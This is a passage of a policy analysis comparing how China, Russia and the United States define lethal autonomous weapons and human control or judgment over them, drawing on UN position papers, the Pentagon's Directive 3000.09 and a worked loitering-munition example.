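In December 2021 China's arms control envoy, Li Song, presented a position paper on military artificial intelligence as a whole at the Sixth Review Conference and called for international rules. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. The position paper also covered military policy, law and ethics, research, risk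 control and international cooperation.

In 2016, China asked whether a machine could obey the law of war, whereas much of Li's message was about how powerful states might use AI against weaker ones. Russia makes a similar complaint about Western governments, but China combined it with a call for new rules.

### The two tiers of 2022

In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The prohibition could take the form of a legal instrument, again modelled on the blinding laser protocol.

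China defined unacceptable weapons by the same five traits it had used to define LAWS in 2018: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It proposed a ban on weapons with all five traits. It opposed general prohibitions, arguing that a weapon can be autonomous at some stages of an attack without being indiscriminate, and that a broad ban could weaken countries' legitimate defence.

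China says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". It explains that this means the weapons can be used in a secure, reliable and manageable way, that humans can suspend them at any time, and that they comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. This is the closest China comes to defining human control. It is stricter than Russia's wording in requiring that a human be able to intervene, since Russia's might let another machine do so.

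Some weapons fit neither category. A drone that hunts tanks, cannot learn, and has no contact with its operator after launch lacks at least one of the five traits, so China would not ban it as unacceptable. But nobody can suspend it, so it does not meet the conditions for an acceptable weapon either. Mako reads the proposal as permitting any weapon that lacks one of the traits, as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper does not use the word "appropriate", and China's conditions for acceptable weapons are stricter than Mako's summary suggests. In practice the result may be the same as in Mako's reading, because China proposed an international ban only for unacceptable weapons.

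Being able to suspend a weapon also gives a person less control than having to approve each attack. Mako compares China's approach to "on the loop" supervision. This may overstate the human role, since China requires that somebody be able to suspend the weapon but not that anybody watch it. If a bus stops beside the tank, an operator can prevent the strike only after noticing the bus.

In its August 2026 remarks, INHR said that human control requires a person who can understand, supervise and direct a system whose behaviour may change over time, as well as intervene in it. It warned that a system could remain nominally under human control while pursuing its objectives in ways the commander never intended. China's ban would cover one extreme form of this, a weapon that learns beyond what people expect, but only if the weapon also had the other four traits.

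### National measures

China wrote that countries "should decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable weapons, according to their national situation. It said they should take steps to reduce risk, regulate weapons by type and level, and train the people who develop and use them. China also asked countries to restrain their own research and development, and suggested that they share experience through case studies and workshops.

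China's support for national measures on acceptable weapons is hard to reconcile with its 2016 position that national weapon reviews could not address its concerns because they varied between states and were not binding. National measures would have the same weakness, and they would apply to nearly all autonomous weapons. China might answer that a treaty would cover the worst weapons, leaving only the less dangerous ones to national rules. But whether a weapon is less dangerous depends largely on whether people can actually suspend it, and each state would judge that for itself.

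Mako adds that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its weapon reviews. Mako also thinks that accountability becomes harder to establish when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. This concern is fair, but it does not apply only to China. Russia at least names a responsible official, which China did not do in 2022.

China emphasizes ethics more than Russia does. In its 2022 paper, China suggested that states might draw up ethical norms "as a priority" because the technology was changing quickly. Governments can agree on such norms faster than on a treaty, though norms are also easier to ignore.

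### Statements from 2024 to 2026

China's later statements repeat the promise of human control but drop most of the detail. In October 2024 the Chinese delegation told the First Committee that relevant weapon systems "should remain under human control" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), its views on military AI submitted to the UN in April 2025, China again supported human control and again wanted countries to set their own rules "based on their national conditions".

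The phrase is missing from both the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered in the First Committee that October, and China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties, dated 27 November. But *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper released by the State Council Information Office on the same day as the working paper, stated that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. So the omissions do not show a change of policy.

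China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, went slightly further in June 2026 by adding "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The phrase resembles the 2022 condition that people can suspend a weapon at any time, but the university's summary does not mention suspension.

| Date | Document | Wording on people and machines | Position on a LAWS treaty |
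|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Position paper for the CCW | The human role needs "a strict definition" | Supports a protocol on use |
| August 2022 | Working paper for the expert group | "human-machine interaction"; "always under human control" | Suggests a ban on unacceptable systems |
| October 2024 | First Committee statement | "under human control" | "when conditions are ripe" |
| April 2025 | Submission on military AI | "under human control" | No mention |
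| October 2025 | First Committee statement | AI should be "controllable" | "when the conditions are mature" |
| November 2025 | Working paper for the CCW parties | "people centered" | No mention |
| November 2025 | White paper, part on military AI | "human primacy"; "under human control" | No mention |
| June 2026 | Ambassador's speech, as summarised | "under human control at all times" | No mention |

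Many of these documents refer to "relevant" weapon systems. China does not say which systems are relevant, so the promise might cover every weapon that uses AI or only some.

China has hinted at why it wants human control. In the white paper, the purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, spoke in March 2026 of avoiding "technological runaway". Jiang was answering a question about reported American pressure on technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, so the remark was partly a criticism of the United States.

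Both explanations are about keeping weapons under their commanders' control. A drone that attacks only the kind of target it was sent to find, inside the area it was given, is still under control and has done nothing unauthorised, even if nobody checked the particular tank it hit. The campaigners at Article 36, by contrast, wanted human control so that a person would weigh the circumstances of each attack. China states concern for civilians and regularly warns against indiscriminate killing, but it does not connect this with a duty to check each target.

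China is also vague about responsibility. It wrote in April 2025 that humans must always be the "final subject of responsibility", and repeated the idea in the white paper. It does not specify in either document whether this means the operator, the commander, the developer or the state.

### When conditions are "ripe"

China still says that it wants a treaty, but its wording has changed since 2016, when it supported a protocol and asked for discussion of definitions "now". In October 2024 it said that states needed to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and hoped for consensus on definition, characterization and scope as soon as possible. A year later it said explicitly that states should seek consensus on "working characterisations" and the scope of regulation before they negotiate.

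The Chinese version of the 2025 statement, *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, is a little more demanding. It calls on states to "reach agreement" (达成一致) first, where the English has "seek consensus". It also adds 等问题, roughly "and other such issues", after characteristics and scope. This usually means that a list is open, so China could name further conditions later. The change from "ripe" to "mature" in the English probably isn't significant, because 条件成熟 can be translated either way.

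There is a reasonable case for settling the scope first, because a government can hardly tell what it would give up in a treaty if nobody knows whether the treaty covers its missiles and air defences. China raised this worry in August 2026, telling the expert group that loose wording might bring missiles into the definition. But states often settle a treaty's scope while negotiating it. At the same meeting, Pakistan said that no arms control instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and Switzerland wanted to leave the final scope to negotiations.

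China has set conditions for a treaty in a body that decides by consensus, so any state, including China, can prevent agreement on a definition and keep those conditions from being met. China's support for a treaty "when conditions are ripe" therefore commits it to very little, though this does not prove that China set the conditions to delay a treaty. In November 2025, China abstained when the First Committee voted on a resolution urging progress on an instrument.

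By September 2026 states had met part of what China asked for. The expert group's final report, adopted by consensus, includes a characterisation of LAWS. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, China welcomed the report and said it expected the Review Conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not say in those remarks whether conditions for a treaty were now ripe or what was still missing.

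### Competing interests within China

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, tried to explain why China supports a ban while defining the banned weapons so narrowly. They looked at what Chinese actors do in four areas (the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy) instead of treating China as a single actor with one plan. They also examined the ideas about proper human control that arise from that work. Their approach combines research on international norms with practice theory, which studies how people's routine activities shape what they come to regard as normal or acceptable.

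Qiao-Franco and Bode found that China's understanding of human-machine interaction has "many shades of grey". China repeatedly supports a legal ban on LAWS, but it defines them narrowly, separating them from the uses of AI that it considers "beneficial". Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute this ambivalence to competition between the four areas, which produces different ideas of human control and machine autonomy.

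In August 2026, China's delegation told the expert group that defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) too narrowly would leave loopholes, while defining them too broadly would hold back future technology. But every change it proposed that day would have narrowed the definition. It wanted to delete a sentence under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when people have set its potential targets in advance, and to limit LAWS to weapons designed to kill people.

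Mako offers a simpler explanation, that China's position is comfortable and carries little risk. China can speak up for humanitarian principles while keeping the freedom to develop supervised autonomous weapons, which would suit its armed forces. This is compatible with Qiao-Franco and Bode's account, since they also study the armed forces' interests. The two explanations differ on whether Chinese officials designed the ambiguity or arrived at it because different institutions wanted different things.

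The papers contain some evidence for each view. China's statements on human control vary from one document to the next, even on the same day, and China first doubted national weapon reviews but later preferred national measures. Such differences would be expected if several institutions helped draft the statements, although a government can also change its mind or shorten a speech. The five traits have hardly changed since 2018, and Mako found the same threshold in China's contributions to the expert group in 2025. Chinese officials therefore seem to have agreed for years at least on which weapons to ban.

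## The United States' written papers on human judgment

The United States brought the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the UN from a Department of Defense directive. *DoDD 3000.09* (November 2012), issued eighteen months before the first Geneva meeting, required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. American diplomats have defended that standard ever since and have resisted replacing "judgment" with "control".

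An internal directive is in one way better evidence than a paper for a UN meeting, because Pentagon staff have to follow it. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it without asking Congress, and outsiders rarely learn how officials have applied it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense revised *DoDD 3000.09* in January 2023 and kept the sentence about human judgment almost word for word. The revised directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles.

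Neither version explains what makes a level of judgment "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted the omission in March 2023. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says the phrase still lacked a clear definition.

Before the armed forces field a weapon, testers must check its hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, and the department must prepare training and doctrine for it. The test results should give enough confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot do so, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's display and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

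A drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley for twenty minutes could meet all these requirements without anyone approving a shot. The commander would exercise judgment in choosing the valley, the time and the type of target.

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an American officer who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called this "simply wrong". Lawfare has described another common mistake, the belief that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bans certain kinds of weapon.

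The directive requires engineers to ensure that a weapon is "designed to allow" human judgment. Whether commanders then exercise that judgment depends on their training, their orders and the law of war, which the directive separately requires them to follow.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, as the trade publication Breaking Defense explained when the revised version appeared. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. The reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the testing is adequate and that lawyers have examined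 the weapon.

Many weapons are exempt from review by these officials, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks, such as the Phalanx gun. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole. The criticism is fair, because urgent need in wartime is also what most tempts commanders to use a weapon before testing is finished.

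Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged programme managers. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon over several months whether it had approved any autonomous weapons, and officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department has ever rejected a weapon because it left too little to human judgment.

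The revision made the procedure clearer without making it much stricter. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to help officials through the process. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new text, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

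### Judgment instead of control

In November 2017 the United States submitted two working papers to the expert group's first session. In the paper on autonomy in weapon systems, it argued that the law of war binds people, not machines. The person who uses a weapon, rather than the weapon itself, has to decide whether an attack is proportionate, taking into account how the weapon is likely to behave, much as a gunner takes account of a shell's blast. In the paper on characteristics, the United States argued that the group could discuss autonomous weapons without agreeing on a legal definition, and it did not want a definition written for the purpose of banning the weapons it covered.

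The United States explained the word "judgment" most fully in an August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction. It said the main purpose of this interaction was to make sure that machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. It argued that some functions are better left to a computer, citing Phalanx and the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, which can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

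In the paper, the United States also explained why it did not want "control" as the standard. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, by "reflexively pressing a button" whenever the machine recommends a strike. A commander can also exercise careful judgment in ordering a strike with a missile that nobody can steer after launch.

One of the American examples shows the danger of pressing the button by reflex. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The American crew fired and killed both airmen. The crew controlled the launch, but they had very little time and had to rely on the information the system gave them.

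The distinction is a strong objection to a bare requirement of "human control", but a weaker one to "meaningful human control" as Article 36 had defined it. That standard already requires adequate information about the target and its surroundings, and a soldier who approves strikes by reflex would not meet it. Both sides can therefore agree that pressing a button is not enough. They disagree about whether a person must judge each attack or may judge a whole mission in advance, a choice the American standard leaves to the state using the weapon.

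### Whether a control standard would rule out more accurate weapons

The United States also argues that autonomy can save civilian lives. In a March 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, it described munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that helps commanders notice civilians or estimate the damage from a strike, and automatic functions that guide a weapon to its target. It added that systems that shoot down incoming rockets give soldiers more time, so they need not fire back at once. If autonomy does these things, a rule requiring human control could keep armies from using more accurate weapons. For example, a homing bomb that steers itself for the last few seconds can hit the right building when an unguided bomb, aimed entirely by the crew, might land in the next street.

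The argument is convincing for the homing bomb, but in that case a person has already chosen the building. In a 2019 paper on applying the law of war, the United States distinguished three situations: a machine may help strike a target that a person has selected, supply information for a person's decision, or select targets that the operator did not know about when switching the weapon on. Most of the benefits described in the 2018 paper come from the first two situations, but the dispute in Geneva is mostly about the third.

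The ICRC's answer, in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, begins with that third situation. The user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike, and so has difficulty foreseeing and limiting the harm. Greater accuracy does not remove this difficulty, because a drone can mistake a tractor for a tank and still hit it precisely.

The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the types of target, duration, area and situations of use for the rest, and require that people be able to supervise them and intervene. Homing bombs and ship-mounted guns that fire at missiles could operate under those rules, so the American warning is a weak argument against this proposal. It is a stronger argument against requiring a person to approve every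 target. If an enemy jammed radio links, an army under that requirement would have to either not attack or use a cruder weapon that needs no link.

Many states have also concluded that they can accept the word "control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording, but a British defence document describes "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". If a close military ally can use the term without giving up its guided weapons, the threat that American papers attribute to the term would come only from a strict definition, which the 42 states would still have to agree on.

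### Proposals with allies

The United States opposed a treaty throughout these years but offered alternatives. In December 2021 it suggested a non-binding code of conduct. In 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing a list of principles and good practices. In 2023 the same six governments and Poland tabled *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the most detailed text the United States has sponsored in the expert group.

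The articles were based on existing IHL prohibitions. States would not use autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use lawfully. Nor would they design such weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. Other articles dealt with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and included measures such as limiting a weapon's targets and its time and area of operation.

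These articles would ban a drone built to attack villagers, or one that fires at anything that moves. They would not automatically ban a drone that spends a day searching several villages for tanks, because a state could argue that its software distinguishes military targets from civilians well enough. The articles contain no general duty of human control, whereas a rival draft protocol from a group of mostly Latin American states would have made meaningful human control a legal requirement.

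The articles are written like a treaty, but the United States did not want them to become one. Critics can reasonably object that they forbid only what is already illegal. Restating the law is still somewhat useful, because governments that agree on how distinction applies to software will find it harder to deny a violation later. But the articles would do little about the problem that worries the ICRC most, which is a weapon that appears lawful but whose user cannot foresee what it will hit.

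### The 2023 political declaration

The United States also looked for support outside the expert group. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, it presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it revised that November after talks with other governments. The declaration is not legally binding and covers every military use of AI, from logistics software to weapons.

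The revised version has ten measures. Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They should also train personnel well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and avoid trusting a machine too readily. They should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

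The February version had gone further. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI, and for "human control and involvement" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both phrases were absent by November. The nuclear clause suggests that the United States did not object to the word "control" where it wanted a person to make every decision. It resisted the word for conventional weapons, where it wanted to keep other options.

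By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. The declaration therefore shows what the United States and its partners could agree on, and it places no obligation, even a political one, on the two governments whose weapons most concern American planners.

### Policy under the second Trump administration

The directive did not change in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. By then the Pentagon's leaders had changed their tone. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In a strategy memo published the same month, the department promised an "'AI-first'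 warfighting force", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, then gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or kept its update internal. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy.

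Trump kept the idea that people remain responsible. Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies stay accountable for meeting its obligations on civil liberties and lawful use, and AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This wording is closer to supervision than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But it applies to AI systems in general and does not specify that anyone must be able to correct a weapon before it fires.

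The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Trump wanted the updated directive to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", and complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Much of the memorandum's discussion of control concerns suppliers, which must not be able to disable or alter systems that American forces depend on. The memorandum also criticises unnamed competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", so the administration still treats oversight as something that sets the United States apart.

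Trump did revoke one earlier policy outright, National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden signed in 2024. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. The new memorandum rescinds both Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance" without adding a similar rule.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted firmer language. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego 2026). On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and begin to define the phrase. According to Liang, the bill would require that operators be able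 to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, that a fail-safe allow manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The committee also wanted the department to "ensure personnel exercise" judgment, which is a stronger duty than designing a weapon to allow it.

The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and did not intend its rules to hold such weapons back. Its Republican majority accepted the rules, which two Democrats had largely written. The House committee's version also asked the Pentagon to update the directive but gave it much more discretion. In June it was uncertain whether the Senate's wording would become law.

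Analysts disagreed about how much the directive needed to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a limited update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the department should also treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That change would matter for human judgment because an officer who approves a target selected by such software may have no other information about it.

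The effect of written standards also depends on whether programme offices follow them. According to NPR, a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The pressure to move fast is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new military command that is to begin work by October 2027 and "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons and vehicles.

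The administration was more flexible about wording in Geneva than the 2018 American papers suggest. On 4 September 2026, one day after the deadline for the new directive, the United States let the expert group adopt by consensus a text that requires control as well as human judgement.

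## Which weapons the three sets of papers cover

A promise of human control over autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons a government counts as autonomous. The United States uses a broad definition that includes weapons armies already have. Russia's definition excludes anything it regards as ordnance, and China has proposed banning only weapons that combine five unusual traits. A munition that finds and destroys radars by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under Russia's, and China would not ban it.

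The differences are large enough to complicate even neutral descriptions of the talks. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, Anand and Puscas (2023) used the expert group's own cumbersome phrase, "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS", so that they could compare governments' proposals without taking sides.

### Russia's definition

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" whose purpose is to perform combat or support tasks "without any involvement of the operator". The definition does not require the machine to carry a weapon, so an unarmed supply robot might qualify.

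Russia does not explain what "ordnance" includes. The word normally means shells, bombs, missiles and other things an army uses up when it attacks. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018) uses "munition" instead. It gives the defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is "an unmanned piece of technical equipment that is not a munition" and that works by itself, by remote control or by a mixture of the two. This definition was much wider than the 2024 text in one respect, because it included machines that an operator steers from a distance.

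The 2018 paper also excludes unguided munitions, laser- and wire-guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance, a list very similar to the one in the American directive. The list is puzzling, because a definition that leaves out every munition has no need to exclude particular kinds. A Russian diplomat could cite the list to argue that the definition still covers a munition that picks its own targets, but the plain wording of both papers suggests that it does not.

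In 2018 Russia also said that existing systems "with a high degree of automation/autonomy" should not count as LAWS. It opposed discussing drones in this context because it considered them one group of such systems. The 2024 text is milder. Russia no longer mentions drones, and says only that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for immediate restrictions and bans. It is unclear whether Russia would now accept that drones can be LAWS.

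Russia also opposes defining these weapons by their functions alone, partly because it argued in 2018 that such a definition would include automated systems already in service. The Russian Foreign Ministry has also complained that a draft General Assembly resolution switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which it thought could cause legal uncertainty. The complaint has some merit, because without the word "lethal" the subject could include a device that only jams a radar.

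### China's five traits

China listed these "basic characteristics" of an unacceptable autonomous weapon in 2022:

1. Lethality: the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. Autonomy: from the start of its task to the end, people neither intervene in nor control what the weapon does.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
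4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China had used the same traits in 2018 to define LAWS as a whole, but it said in 2022 that its new categories would not hamper further discussion of the definition. The 2022 paper comes closest to a general definition with the phrase "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". That phrase covers far more weapons than the 2018 definition, but China did not say how autonomous a platform has to be to qualify.

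China also wanted the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that target equipment from weapons that target people. It saw no humanitarian problem with a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone, since the drone's autonomy is not used to kill.

### The American definition

Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch noticed that the Pentagon changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator" in 2023, but the change means little because the new text defines an operator as a person.

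The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) presented the Pentagon's definitions to the expert group. It explained that officials had written the definitions with existing weapons in mind, and that autonomy depends on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is. A missile with a simple sensor can therefore be autonomous, while an advanced AI program that only advises an officer is not.

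The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force. It also covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which Russia's definition excludes.

The Department of Defense also defines operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Tan roughly matches the operator-supervised category to a human "on the loop" and the semi-autonomous category to a human "in the loop".

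The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. If an officer sends a weapon to attack tanks in general rather than a particular column of them, the weapon selects the target.

### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. It searches an area of 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes and attacks any enemy radar it recognises, without human approval. The operator can call it off by radio, and its software does not learn in flight.

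The munition is unmanned, as Russia's 2024 definition requires, but the definition excludes it because it is ordnance. The radio link might exclude it even if it were not ordnance, since an operator who can cancel the attack is arguably involved in it. The 2018 paper gives another reason to exclude it, since armies already have munitions of this kind, such as the Harpy.

China's traits give the same result for different reasons. The munition has a lethal charge, so it probably meets the lethality requirement, although it would not if China succeeded in limiting LAWS to weapons designed to kill people, as it proposed in August 2026. Whether the munition meets the autonomy requirement is debatable, because nobody approves the attack but the operator keeps some control through the radio. It clearly lacks the other three traits, since the operator can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it does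 not learn. China would therefore not ban it, and it could even count as acceptable because a person can suspend it.

Under the American directive, the first question is whether an operator selected the target. The operator chose an area and a type of target, "radars", which is not a specific target group, so the munition selects its own targets and is autonomous. If the operator can monitor it well enough to stop it in time, it is also operator-supervised. It would still need the senior officials' approval, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers the defence of bases, ships and vehicles, and this munition goes out to search for targets.

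The same munition could be classified differently depending on how it is used. If the army knew of one radar in the area and launched the munition so that its sensor would most likely find only that radar, the munition would count as semi-autonomous under the directive. The Pentagon puts some homing weapons in this category because of the tactics and procedures that crews follow. The classification then depends on good intelligence, because if a second radar has arrived overnight, the munition may attack a target that nobody selected.

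### Changing one feature at a time

Each row after the first changes one feature of the munition and leaves the rest as they were.

| Version | Russia's 2024 definition | China's proposed ban | American directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original munition | Not covered: it is ordnance | Not covered: at most two of the five traits | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| No abort link | Not covered: still ordnance | Not covered: three traits | Autonomous, unsupervised |
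| Reusable drone | Unclear: no longer ordnance, but the operator can intervene | Not covered: at most two traits | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| A person approves each strike | Not covered: ordnance, and the operator is involved | Not covered: one trait | Semi-autonomous |

Removing the abort link makes the weapon harder to control than any other change in the table does, but it does not change Russia's answer. Under China's scheme, the munition now fits neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable category.

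Replacing the munition with a drone that fires a missile and flies home makes a difference only under Russia's definition, although the two weapons would have much the same effect on their victims. The drone would fit Russia's 2024 wording more clearly if it also had no abort link, so both changes are needed to produce a clear example of a LAWS. Even then, Russia could object to including drones, as it did in 2018.

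If a person approves each strike, the American directive treats the munition as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous, while the Russian and Chinese positions on it stay the same. The directive still treats the munition as autonomous if it has a second mode in which it attacks without a person's approval and the army intends to use that mode. A semi-autonomous weapon remains subject to the directive but does not need the senior officials' approval.

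American policy thus covers all four versions and prohibits none of them. Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop. A broad definition is easier to accept when it leads to tests and reviews rather than a ban.

### Why all five traits matter

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five traits, so a weapon that lacks any one of them would be exempt. Some traits are easy to leave out. For example, a designer could add a radio receiver that switches the weapon off and argue that its operation can now be terminated, even if an enemy could jam the receiver within minutes.

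The requirement of indiscriminate killing narrows the ban most. The rule of distinction already prohibits using a weapon that kills regardless of its targets, so a treaty would not outlaw any attack that is now lawful. It could still forbid states to build or sell such a weapon.

The learning requirement is also hard to apply because somebody would have to establish what people expected the weapon to learn, and the state that built it would hold the best evidence. China seems to have recognized part of this difficulty, since it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

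A ban would have to require more than one of the traits, because a ban on every weapon with at least one would include rifles, which are lethal. But states could require fewer than the full set. A ban on weapons that combine lethality, autonomy and the impossibility of termination would cover the radar-hunting munition without its abort link, however well it distinguished radars from other objects.

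China's paper also says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should include, but are "not limited to", the five on its list. Adding a sixth could narrow or widen the ban, depending on how the list is read. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, a sixth would narrow the ban further. If the list gives reasons for finding a weapon unacceptable, another reason could widen the ban, for example to weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

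In the next paragraph of the paper, China wrote that weapons with all five traits "clearly" have "anti-human characteristics". It did not say what should happen to a weapon with four, so it did not strictly rule out banning one. China could accept a wider ban without contradicting its paper, but it could also ask for another condition. The narrow reading, that a ban would cover only weapons with all five traits, fits its record better because it opposed general prohibitions in the same paper. In November 2025, China was still referring other governments to its earlier position papers (People's Republic of China, 2025).

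### The dispute over narrow definitions

Critics say that the traits China lists describe a weapon that hardly anyone would build. Lawfare said in 2018 that China characterised autonomous weapons "very narrowly". Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, called the threshold "remarkably narrow" and argued that it leaves out many capabilities China itself is developing. Mako worries most that using these weapons could still break the law in practice, for instance if they fail to tell civilians from fighters in crowded surroundings.

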